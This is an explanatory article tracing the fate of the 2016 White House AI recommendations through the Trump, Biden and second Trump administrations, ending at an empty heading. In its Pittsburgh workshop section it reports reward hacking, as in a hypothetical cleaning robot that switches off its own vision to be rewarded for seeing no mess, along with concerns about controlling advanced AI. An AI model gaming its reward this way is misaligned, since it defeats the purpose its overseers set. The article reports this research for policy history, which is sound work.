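# What Became of the 2016 White House AI Recommendations, from Obama to the Second Trump Administration

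## How recommendations become federal policy

In October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency, the Executive Office of the President published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with 23 numbered recommendations. The report followed a series of public workshops and came out alongside a plan for federally funded AI research. A report on AI and jobs came later that year. Donald Trump took office in January 2017, Joe Biden in 2021, and Trump again in 2025.

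None of these successors had to act on the 2016 report. A recommendation is advice, and it lapses when the people who gave it leave, unless someone has turned it into something with more force, such as an order, a budget line or a law. Four federal bodies did most of this.

### The four bodies

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which ran the workshops, is the president's science staff. Presidents used to set up science boards as they liked, and their successors often disbanded them. After Richard Nixon abolished the existing White House arrangement, Congress established OSTP as a permanent office by law in 1976, as Blevins (2023) recounts in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service study. The Senate must confirm OSTP's director, who advises the president and coordinates research across agencies but has no general power to give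 those agencies orders.

OSTP is also very small. Congress gave it just under $8 million for fiscal year 2023, and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, shows the same sum for 2025 and 2026. OSTP's staff list from October 2022 had 136 names, but its own budget paid for only roughly 33 full-time positions that year. Many of the others are on loan from agencies or universities, or are fellows who generally come for a year. When they leave, the office presumably loses much of its knowledge.

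OSTP influences policy most effectively through the budget. Each year, it and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) send agencies a memorandum on research priorities. OSTP then comments while OMB and the agencies negotiate. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final decisions.

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which Bill Clinton created by executive order in 1993, issued the 2016 report. The president formally chairs the council, and its members include Cabinet secretaries, but Blevins writes that it rarely meets with the president or Cabinet members present and that OSTP staff do the work with agency officials. The council has no appropriation of its own, so agencies fund it. They contributed about $18 million in fiscal 2018, and the document that records their shares is informally called the "Pass the Hat" report. Every president since Clinton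 has kept the NSTC. Any of them could have revoked Clinton's order, though Congress has since assigned the council duties by statute, which would make abolishing it awkward.

OMB has far more power than either. It prepares the president's budget proposal, releases money to agencies in instalments after Congress has approved it, reviews draft executive orders, and writes memoranda that agencies must follow. In *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*, Riccard, Brass and Schwemle (2023) write that OMB must carry out the duties Congress has given it while also pursuing the president's preferences, and that the two can conflict. Under Obama, OMB's website described the office as the "implementation and enforcement arm of Presidential policy".

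The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is further from the White House, in the Commerce Department. It develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate. NIST now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The center began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute.

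### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks instruments by how hard they are to undo. The ranking is rough, and the middle rows could reasonably be ordered differently.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | Anyone, by ignoring it | Nothing |
| Strategic plan | The body that wrote it, or the agencies meant to follow it | A new plan, or neglect |
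| Executive order | Any later president alone; Congress, within limits | One signature; for Congress, a statute or a denial of funds |
| OMB memorandum | OMB, under the president | A new memorandum |
| Voluntary standard | NIST can withdraw the text; each user decides whether to go on using it | Many separate decisions |
| Appropriation | Congress | Usually, declining to renew the money next year |
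| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | A new statute |

A report's recommendations can move quickly toward policy when the administration that published them wants to act on them. In July 2026 OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a set of recommendations on federal research. OSTP and OMB also issued guidance telling research agencies to align their fiscal 2028 budget priorities with it, according to *OSTP Releases "Science* (2026), a notice from the American Educational Research Association. The 2016 report had only three months to gain similar backing before the administration changed. A strategic plan carries a little more weight than a report because agencies have usually helped to write it, but each agency still has to find the money in its own budget.

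Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an executive order has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. It does not expire when the president leaves office, but a successor can revoke it at once without consulting anybody. For example, in April 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Obama revoked that order in January 2009.

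Congress seldom changes or repeals an executive order, because a president who supports the order can veto the bill. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. Congress can also refuse to fund an order, or protect it by writing its terms into law, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to end those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute.

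An executive order can remain in force without achieving its policy. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the order Obama signed in 2009 as a first step towards closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. An order's effects can also outlast it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on returning to office, but, as Brookings pointed out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, that did not deal with what agencies had already done under the order. Those actions have to be undone separately. For this reason, when Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also instructed agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines that put them into effect.

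An OMB memorandum is a more modest document than an executive order but can be harder to get rid of. In April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on how agencies use AI with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He could not cancel the old guidance without replacing it, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers and publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. OMB had wide discretion over what went into the memorandum.

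Voluntary standards don't fit the ranking for a different reason. They rank near the bottom in force because they bind nobody. But a company that has built its testing or contracts around a NIST document may have reasons to keep using it, and NIST cannot make the company stop.

The president proposes appropriations, and Congress decides them. In a 2026 letter, Representative Valerie Foushee wrote that Congress had just rejected the president's "drastic cuts" to science agencies. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, down from $1,847.1 million. About two-thirds of the drop is money that Congress had added for one-time projects, but the request would also end a $175 million manufacturing programme. It would raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million. These are only requests, and Congress may approve different amounts. Even after Congress votes the money,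 the executive keeps some control over it, because OMB can attach conditions when it releases the funds.

Only a later statute can change a statute, but presidents still have a good deal of room in how they apply one. The law that created OSTP allows up to four Senate-confirmed associate directors, so a president can leave these posts empty without breaking the law or needing Congress to amend it. Obama filled four of them, George W. Bush two and Trump, in his first term, one. In February 2023, under Biden, all four were vacant.

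### Text, institution and function

Asking whether a policy survived therefore means asking at least three questions: whether its text is still in force, whether the institution it created still exists, and whether anyone still does the work it required. In a hypothetical case, a president orders the health department to set up a Triage Software Office and to run yearly tests of every program that hospitals use to rank emergency patients. The next president revokes the order, but Congress keeps funding the office, which now helps software companies sell abroad. Meanwhile, the hospitals' insurers want to pay fewer claims, so they hire a university laboratory to run the yearly tests. The order is no longer in force and the office does different work, but the testing continues and patients are about as safe as before.

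Something similar happened in space policy. In December 2025 Trump revoked the order that had continued the National Space Council, and OSTP took over coordinating space policy, as ExecutiveGov reported in *OSTP Takes Lead in Coordinating National Space Policy After Council Revocation*. An order can also re-establish a body well before that body resumes its work. In January 2025 Trump signed an order re-creating the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. He announced 13 appointments to it in March 2026, according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026).

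With that separation in hand, the possible fates of a recommendation are:

- **Carried out:** an agency or other body did substantially what the recommendation asked.
- **Partly carried out:** some of the agencies acted, or they took some of the steps and stopped.
- **Converted:** the institution or rule continues but serves a different purpose, like the Triage Software Office.
- **Drifted:** the text is still formally in place, but it has stopped having effect or circumstances have outgrown it.
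- **Revoked:** someone with the authority to do so formally cancelled the instrument.
- **Abandoned:** nobody cancelled anything; the work stopped, or never began.
- **Reinvented:** the function came back later in a new instrument, whether or not the people who wrote it knew of the original.

One recommendation can receive several of these labels over ten years. Agencies might carry it out, a president might revoke it, and a later official might reinvent it. "Revoked" describes only what happened to the text.

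### Telling descent from resemblance

If an agency in 2023 did what the 2016 report recommended, it may have acted because of the report, or it may equally have faced the same problem and chosen the obvious solution. This attribution problem is serious here because American AI policy repeats itself so much. *Technology Policy*, a May 2024 comparison from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, found "substantial and surprising overlap" between Trump's first term and Biden's, with both administrations seeking "trustworthy" AI in government and American leadership in the technology. Some of that overlap is inherited, but some surely arose because both sets of officials were advised by many of the same agencies and worried about the same Chinese competition. The institute claims only a "plausible case" that Biden's controls on chip exports continued a strategy from the Trump years.

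To show descent one needs a path from the earlier document to the later one. Four kinds of evidence bear on this.

Copied wording is persuasive evidence of influence when the words are unusual, but much official language is standard. The 2016 report describes the NSTC as the "principal means" of coordinating science policy across the executive branch and mentions "clear national goals". The White House's *Office of science and technology policy* page under Trump uses "principal mechanism" and "clear national goals". The page clearly draws on an older text, but probably a stock description of the council passed from one administration to the next, so the match doesn't show that anyone in 2026 was following the 2016 report. Comparing wording can also miss policies that did carry over. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump ordered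 agencies in September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so a search for matching phrases will now understate how much federal policy has stayed the same.

*Explicit citation* is the best evidence, and administrations do sometimes cite a predecessor from the other party. Vought's 2025 memorandum refers agencies to an Obama-era OMB memorandum of August 2016 for guidance on sharing computer code. The absence of a citation proves little, because a new president has strong political reasons not to credit the last one, and officials may borrow an idea without knowing where it came from.

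*The same office* is evidence that recommendations could have been passed on to later policymakers. The NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI behind the 2016 report still existed in December 2022, when its name appeared on a budget document. That makes it more likely that later policy drew on the report. But OSTP's borrowed staff turn over quickly, so an office can keep its name after everyone who remembers the reasons for its past decisions has left.

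People can carry an idea from one administration to the next, even after the office that produced it has closed. Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and has led OSTP since March 2025, so similarities between the two Trump terms are easy to explain. The personal connection to the 2016 recommendations is weaker. Ed Felten, who co-chaired the AI subcommittee, held a White House post of the kind that usually changes hands with the presidency. His co-chair, Michael Garris, was a senior scientist at NIST, where staff commonly stay on.

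A clear citation can show by itself that one policy descends from another, at least on the point where the citation appears. The other three kinds of evidence are weak unless they are combined. Nearly all of the evidence is present for the link between Vought's memorandum and OMB's November 2020 guidance on regulating AI. The memorandum cites the guidance, and OMB issued both while Vought was its director. Few links back to the 2016 recommendations are likely to be as well supported, and "reinvented" is the safer label when the only evidence is that two policies look alike.

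## 2016: The White House workshops and recommendations

On May 3, 2016, with eight and a half months left in Obama's term, deputy US chief technology officer Ed Felten announced that OSTP would co-host four public workshops on AI. A new NSTC subcommittee on AI would meet for the first time the following week. In his post, reprinted in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), Felten wrote that the AI of the day handled narrow tasks and was nothing like the general, adaptable intelligence of humans. He also warned that AI systems could behave in surprising ways, and that people were coming to rely on them for decisions and for running machinery. The workshops would feed into a public report later that year, and the subcommittee would track technical milestones and encourage agencies to use AI.

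### Why the report counts five workshops

Felten's announcement covered Seattle, Washington, Pittsburgh and New York, and Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* gave the same four. OSTP later added a session with Stanford University at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit in Palo Alto. By September, when it released the public's written comments, the White House (2016) was speaking of five events. The Executive Office of the President listed them this way in October:

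| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | Law and governance | University of Washington; National Economic Council |
| June 7 | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI; Computing Community Consortium |
| June 23 | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
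| July 7 | New York | Social and economic effects | New York University; National Economic Council |

More than 2,000 people came in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

Most of the discussion was about AI that already existed. Speakers in Seattle, Washington, D.C., and New York repeatedly raised fairness, and often the software that some judges used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had just published evidence that one such program gave racially biased scores. One speaker compared AI to an administrative agency. Lawmakers give an agency power because it has expertise, but they subject that power to due process, oversight and limits. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for decisions that officials delegate to machines. In New York, Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his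 biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it.

### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon held two events, its own technical workshop on June 27 and the public workshop with OSTP on June 28. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Felten as a speaker on both days. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the technical workshop. Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, spoke at the public one. The 2016 report places Amodei's talk at the public workshop, so the subcommittee seems to have treated the two days as one event.

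Carnegie Mellon University wrote in its announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that many technical leaders now saw confidence in safety as the main limit on the use of AI. It gave the example of a self-driving car that has to get through a highway construction zone on a rainy night.

An attendee who worried about long-term AI risk published notes on the talks. According to these notes, Horvitz wanted researchers to run several models of the world and compare them to find failures that no single model would reveal. He also discussed systems that learn from a reward signal and find a way to get the reward without doing the task. He called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, the elephant in the room, which amused some of the audience. Horvitz said scientists should engage with the experts who were worried, but he didn't say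 whether he thought those experts were right.

Amodei thought that public discussion dwelt too much on human-level and superhuman AI. He saw the long-term dangers as extreme versions of ordinary accidents. It was too early to work on them directly, in his view, and the best preparation was to make current systems safe. His talk summarized *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had written with five colleagues, which the subcommittee later quoted at length. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

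- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away, and has to act well with only occasional checks.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping, and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
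- **Distributional shift:** it learned its habits on a factory floor, and some of them are dangerous in an office.

Matheny asked for verification, validation, security and control in AI systems. He also wanted people to be able to audit a system's decisions, which he considered a weaker demand than having the system explain them. Intelligence analysts care most about rare, high-stakes events with little data, and machine learning handled those poorly. He argued that governments needed benchmarks of AI progress for global security, and he invited the audience to send research proposals to IARPA.

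Other speakers worried at least as much about how the public would react to AI as about the technology itself. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, feared that one bad accident could freeze AI research even if the technology was saving many lives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which he thought Europe had lost to a public backlash. When a panel discussed what government should do, none of the panellists would say that it should regulate the design of AI systems. They preferred guidance and standards for certification.

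The attendee was surprised that almost nobody took long-term risk seriously. Felten thought a robot apocalypse and mass unemployment were both unlikely. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, warned that even a slight mismatch between an AI's values and human values could end very badly, but nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed.

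The attendee admits to keeping what bears on superintelligence and leaving out much of the more mundane material, so these notes make the subject look more prominent than it was. The claim that most participants dismissed the concern rests only on the mood of a room of 70 to 100 people and on about a dozen conversations, in which the attendee never asked directly whether people knew the research on controlling advanced AI. The claim is probably still right, because the main professional association of AI researchers told OSTP much the same thing in writing.

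### What the public told OSTP

OSTP had asked for written comments in June and received 161 responses by the July deadline. According to the Executive Office of the President, commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time. They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, for example by updating vehicle safety standards for self-driving cars.

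The commenters disagreed sharply about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control very advanced AI, published a selection of responses on safety and long-term outcomes. Because MIRI chose them by subject, they don't show how common each view was among all 161 responses.

In MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, who was more worried about people misusing AI, dismissed fears of rogue AI because they assume that machines can become sentient. This objection is weak, since a cleaning robot can switch off its own vision without being conscious. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, made the better objection that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not talk as though it were a known danger.

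Andrew Critch of MIRI countered that researchers needed the habits of security engineers, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. He thought that building something to see what happens was fine for the AI of 2016, but not for a superintelligent machine. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on systems that learn what their users value, so that the field could start before serious problems arose. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

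In his response for the Association for the Advancement of AI, Stephen Smith wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. But he called safety research urgent and wanted someone to create and fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. He also suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, so that people could still oversee them.

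People who disagreed about superintelligence often wanted the same research. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed all five of the cleaning-robot problems as a way to build better products. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the debate, sent OSTP four research topics for dealing with long-term dangers, including two of the same problems, scalable oversight and reward hacking.

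### The 23 recommendations

The subcommittee placed its recommendations at the ends of the report's chapters and did not rank them. The table lists them in chapter order.

| Subject | No. | What it asked for | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 1 | Examine how to use AI responsibly to benefit society; consider partnerships with AI researchers | Private and public institutions |
| | 2 | Give priority to open training data and open data standards | Federal agencies |
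| AI in government | 3 | Explore ways to improve key agencies' capacity to use AI, such as new bodies for high-risk research | Federal government |
| | 4 | Develop a community of practice for government AI practitioners | NSTC subcommittee on AI |
| Regulation | 5 | Draw on senior technical experts when setting rules for AI products | Agencies |
| | 6 | Use every available scheme for hiring and exchanging staff, to bring in more diverse perspectives on technology | Agencies |
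| | 7 | Work with industry and researchers to share more transport data | Department of Transportation |
| | 8 | Invest in automated air traffic management for piloted and autonomous aircraft | US government |
| | 9 | Keep developing rules for automated vehicles and drones | Department of Transportation |
| Monitoring | 10 | Monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones | NSTC subcommittee on AI |
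| | 11 | Monitor AI in other countries | Government |
| | 12 | Keep government informed of progress, including milestones that may be near | Industry |
| Research and jobs | 13 | Give priority to basic and long-term AI research | Federal government |
| | 14 | Start a study of the AI workforce | NSTC subcommittees on AI and on computing research, with its education committee |
| | 15 | Publish a report on AI and jobs by the end of 2016 | Executive Office of the President |
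| Fairness and safety | 16 | Take extra care that AI used in important decisions about individuals is effective and fair | Agencies that use such systems |
| | 17 | Review grant terms so that AI bought with federal money is transparent and has evidence behind it | Agencies that fund state and local governments |
| | 18 | Teach ethics, security, privacy and safety as part of AI and computing courses | Schools and universities |
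| | 19 | Work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering | AI and safety professionals and their societies |
| International and security | 20 | Develop a government-wide strategy for international engagement on AI | US government |
| | 21 | Deepen exchanges with foreign governments and others on AI research | US government |
| | 22 | Account for the effects of AI and cybersecurity on each other | Agencies |
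| | 23 | Complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | US government |

The 23 recommendations are weak commitments. Only Recommendation 15 has a date, and none includes a sum of money. Many are to "explore" or "consider" something, or to continue existing work, so it is hard to tell what would count as failure. Six name a particular body: the Department of Transportation in two, NSTC groups in three, and the Executive Office of the President in one. Six more are addressed to agencies in general and seven to the government as a whole, with no office designated to start the work. Recommendations 1, 12, 18 and 19 depend largely or entirely on people outside the federal government.

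The process probably explains some of this. The subcommittee included 20 departments and agencies and seven White House offices, and vague wording is easier for 27 bodies to accept. An outgoing administration also had little reason to set deadlines that only its successor could meet. It met the one deadline it set, which fell before it left office.

Recommendation 19 is the only one devoted to AI safety as a technical field, and it assigns the government no task. It resembles the Association for the Advancement of AI's request for a discipline of AI safety engineering, but omits the request for funding. It may have come from elsewhere, because speakers in Pittsburgh had called for the same thing. None of the 23 recommendations includes Smith's idea of limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions.

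### The research plan and the jobs report

Money for safety research was a matter for the companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The AI subcommittee had asked the NSTC's subcommittee on networking and computing research to write it on June 15. At the time the government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified research in AI-related technologies. The plan set seven strategies for that research:

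1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for humans and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the country's need for AI researchers.

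So safety and security had its own place in federal research policy, at least on paper. The plan ended by recommending that agencies develop a framework for carrying out the first six strategies, and it called for a study of the research workforce. Most of the decisions about who would do what were still to come. In 2019, Trump's Select Committee on AI kept all seven strategies and added an eighth.

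On December 20, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the report requested in Recommendation 15. It gives estimates that automation threatened 9% to 47% of jobs over the next decade or two. The range is so wide because researchers counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had asked AI experts which whole occupations machines could take over, and arrived at 47%. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks within each job. Most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate, so the OECD researchers estimated that only 9% were at risk of disappearing completely. The Council of Economic Advisers also estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs.

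The White House's main advice was to invest in AI, to educate and train people for the jobs that would remain or appear, and to help those who lost out. It proposed raising federal spending on job training from $3 billion to $18 billion, which would match Germany's spending as a share of the economy and retrain another 2.5 million people a year. Every state would offer 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high or rising fast. Wage insurance would replace up to half of the lost pay of displaced workers who took a lower-paid job. The report also includes Furman's argument against replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, which he thought meant giving up on keeping people in work.

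Most of these measures needed money or legislation from Congress, and Obama, who had already proposed several of them, had only a month left in office. The report can be defended against the charge that it was guessing about the future, because most of its proposals would be worth adopting even if AI changed little. The October report makes a similar argument about superintelligence, but the argument is harder to defend there.

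### The argument about general AI

The subcommittee defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The AI of 2016 was narrow, with separate programs for tasks such as playing Go and labelling photographs. The NSTC's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report, agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because it thought the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not those concerns were justified. It said the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems it could already see, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The committee still thought it prudent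 to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence.

The committee's forecast was less certain than it sounded. In the October report's opening letter, OSTP director John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match general human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Those researchers could have thought it very unlikely by 2036 only if they expected nearly all of the chance to fall between 2036 and 2040. A footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. In December, Holdren and Smith signed a nearly identical sentence that said only "unlikely". They didn't explain the change, which may have been just an edit.

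The subcommittee had good reason to distrust forecasts of imminent general AI. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. One large review of technology forecasts had found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. That finding is equally a reason to distrust a forecast that general AI was "at least decades" away.

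Holdren and Smith's 20-year period has ten years left, so a better test for now is the milestones that researchers gave OSTP in 2016 as signs that general AI might be approaching. One was a single method that could do work that then required several. Another was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The subcommittee's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly. Both milestones have been reached, as one general-purpose model now translates between dozens of languages, writes poetry in them, produces software and interprets images. The caution of 2016 has held up better on the remaining milestone, a robot that could do all the routine housework a person can. In November 2026, Robohub reported that the new report from AI100, Stanford's long-running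 study of AI, lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) among the field's open grand challenges. The subcommittee had cited the first AI100 report.

If the same policies are best whether or not the fears are justified, a bad forecast does no harm. In 2016, largely the same research topics were worth pursuing in either case. Work on reward hacking would help both a company with a faulty product and someone worried about losing control of a superintelligence, which is why Kozak and Bostrom could ask for some of the same things. Better testing and more technical staff in agencies would also have been useful either way.

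It is much less convincing as a claim about institutions. A government that took the fears seriously would have taken some precautions that are useful only if the fears are justified. It might have required companies to report on dangerous capabilities, whereas Recommendation 12 relied on their goodwill. The subcommittee itself saw that competition could make the laboratories more secretive, which would make monitoring harder. Such a government might also have started early on agreements with other countries, which take years to negotiate. Above all, it would have decided in advance what to do when a milestone was reached. The subcommittee was to keep a list of milestones and report on them to senior officials, but none of the recommendations covers how those officials should respond. Obama seems to have been content with that. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, he favoured watching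 for benchmarks of general intelligence over the coming decades, so that later generations could see it coming "and figure it out".

The committee had a reasonable case for not proposing stronger measures. In 2016 there were no general-purpose models to test, and rules written then might easily have regulated the wrong thing. The public comments and the mood in Pittsburgh suggest that stronger proposals would have found few supporters. But this is a case for waiting, which works only if somebody is watching for the time to act. Recommendation 10 gave that job to the AI subcommittee, whose charter ran only until July 31, 2017, according to slides its NIST co-chair presented at the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing meeting. The charter was evidently renewed or replaced later, but in October 2016 that decision was left to the next administration, which had not yet been elected.

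## 2017–2019: Neglect, then a new research plan

The new administration had hardly anyone to continue the AI subcommittee's work. Holdren described OSTP's loss of staff in a *Science* report that Kassel (2017) reposted on a blog. At its peak under Obama, the office had 135 people, two-thirds of them on loan. Those on loan returned to their own employers as the term ended, and by Trump's inauguration only 30 people remained.

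Most of the fall in staff therefore came before Trump could have caused it, but he then left the positions empty. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, obtained a staff list from March 27, 2017, that showed more than 70 of roughly 114 former positions vacant. Kang and Shear (2017) reported in the *New York Times* article *Trump Leaves Science Jobs Vacant, Troubling Critics* that the chief technology officer's staff had gone from 24 people to one. Trump had made a single hire, Kratsios, formerly chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel. OSTP had 35 staff in July, according to the American Geosciences Institute (2017), and 45 later in the year, according to CBS News.

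Some of Trump's advisers wanted to eliminate OSTP, according to the Benton Institute's *Is President Trump Eliminating the White House Science and Tech Office?* That would have required an act of Congress, but Trump could leave the office without leaders by not nominating any. The American Institute of Physics noted that after a year he had nominated neither a director nor any of the director's Senate-confirmed deputies. The Senate confirmed a director, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, in January 2019.

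AI probably suffered less than some other subjects. A White House official told CBS that the remaining staff focused on technology, science and national security, and E&E News' *Climate, energy jobs vanish at science office* reported that nearly everyone who worked only on climate change had left.

The report on AI and jobs fared badly at first. In March 2017, three months after it came out, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that significant disruption of work by AI was "50 to 100" years away and "not even on our radar screen". The report's estimates had covered only the next decade or two. Amy Webb, who runs a forecasting firm, called Mnuchin's view dangerously ignorant in the Los Angeles Times and concluded, though she was guessing, that he hadn't looked at the research. The report's proposals needed a sponsor in the Cabinet, and Mnuchin was evidently not going to be one.

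Terah Lyons, who had co-written the jobs report at OSTP and had an interest in its success, said in Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* that the report was meant as a "layup", or easy shot, for the incoming team. Lyons doubted that anyone was there to act on it, because Trump had not yet named an OSTP director, a chief technology officer or a chair of the Council of Economic Advisers.

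### The 2018 summit and the turn to competition

In May 2018 OSTP hosted the White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence for American Industry. Over 100 senior officials, academic experts, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders attended, a much smaller and more senior group than the 2,000 people at the 2016 workshops. Kratsios, by then deputy chief technology officer, announced a Select Committee on AI under the NSTC.

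MIT Technology Review's *The White House says a new AI task force will protect workers* described the approach as "America first". The government wanted to stay ahead of other countries in AI, but it offered no new funding or overarching plan, and its immigration rules made it harder for foreign AI experts to work in the United States. Kratsios contradicted Mnuchin on jobs, saying that some displacement was inevitable and that the government couldn't sit idle and hope the market would sort it out. But the remedies were modest. A White House fact sheet for the summit listed an apprenticeship programme and $200 million in grants for science and computing education, whereas the 2016 report had proposed raising job-training funding to $18 billion.

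The Select Committee, made up of the heads of the main agencies that fund AI research, was the top layer of a three-layer structure. Below it, the subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which had produced the 2016 recommendations, carried out the committee's instructions and maintained the research plan. A working group of programme managers and technical experts coordinated the research and served as a "community of practice", the term used in Recommendation 4. The 2019 edition of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* states that officials set up this structure to implement the 2016 plan's recommendation on coordination, which makes it one of the most explicit links between the two administrations.

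The change may have been partly a reaction to China, and the timing is consistent with this. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following month, OMB and OSTP's annual guidance on research budgets told agencies to focus on machine learning and autonomous systems, among other emerging technologies. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 also discussed AI's importance.

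But officials usually prepare budget guidance over several months, so they may have chosen AI before they saw the Chinese plan. Other governments were also announcing AI programmes, and private investment was growing fast. In 2019, Kratsios and the Select Committee said they had revised the research plan because of technical progress, industry's spending and a "rapidly evolving international AI landscape". They also wrote of protecting American research from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". China's plan probably added urgency and helps to explain the language of rivalry, but it explains much less about the content of American policy, most of which the Obama administration had written before the Chinese plan existed.

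### Executive Order 13859

On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," which launched the American AI Initiative. Most of its parts have counterparts in the 2016 documents.

| What the order covered | Closest match from 2016 | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for AI in agencies' research budgets | Recommendation 13; research strategy 1 | Agency heads had to take AI into account from fiscal 2020 |
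| Access to federal data, models and computing | Recommendation 2; research strategy 5 | Recommendation 2 covered only data |
| Guidance on regulating AI | Recommendations 5 and 9 | One set of principles for all agencies, meant to reduce barriers to AI |
| Technical standards | Research strategy 6 | NIST had to plan the government's part in developing them |
| Education and training | Recommendation 14; research strategy 7 | Apprenticeships and general skills as well as AI specialists |
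| International work | Recommendations 20 and 21 | Protection of American technology from rivals |

The order had no counterpart to Recommendations 10 and 12, on watching for milestones in AI; Recommendation 17, on evidence and transparency for AI bought with federal grants; or Recommendation 19, on AI safety engineering.

The order gave the old ideas legal force, but its wording left agencies a lot of discretion. Agency heads had to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority", as appropriate to their missions, so an agency could comply by considering AI and then spending its money elsewhere. The order couldn't provide any funding. Congress later wrote the initiative into law.

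OSTP reported on the first year in February 2020. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the achievements included draft principles for regulating AI, a NIST strategy on standards, and American support for the OECD's AI principles. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, had set up a centre to advise agencies on using AI. The National Science Foundation and the Federal Highway Administration were researching privacy techniques that would let outsiders use a large highway dataset remotely. This work was close to the sharing of transport data in Recommendation 7. After one year, most of the achievements were still guidance or preparation.

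### The research plan, from 2016 to 2026

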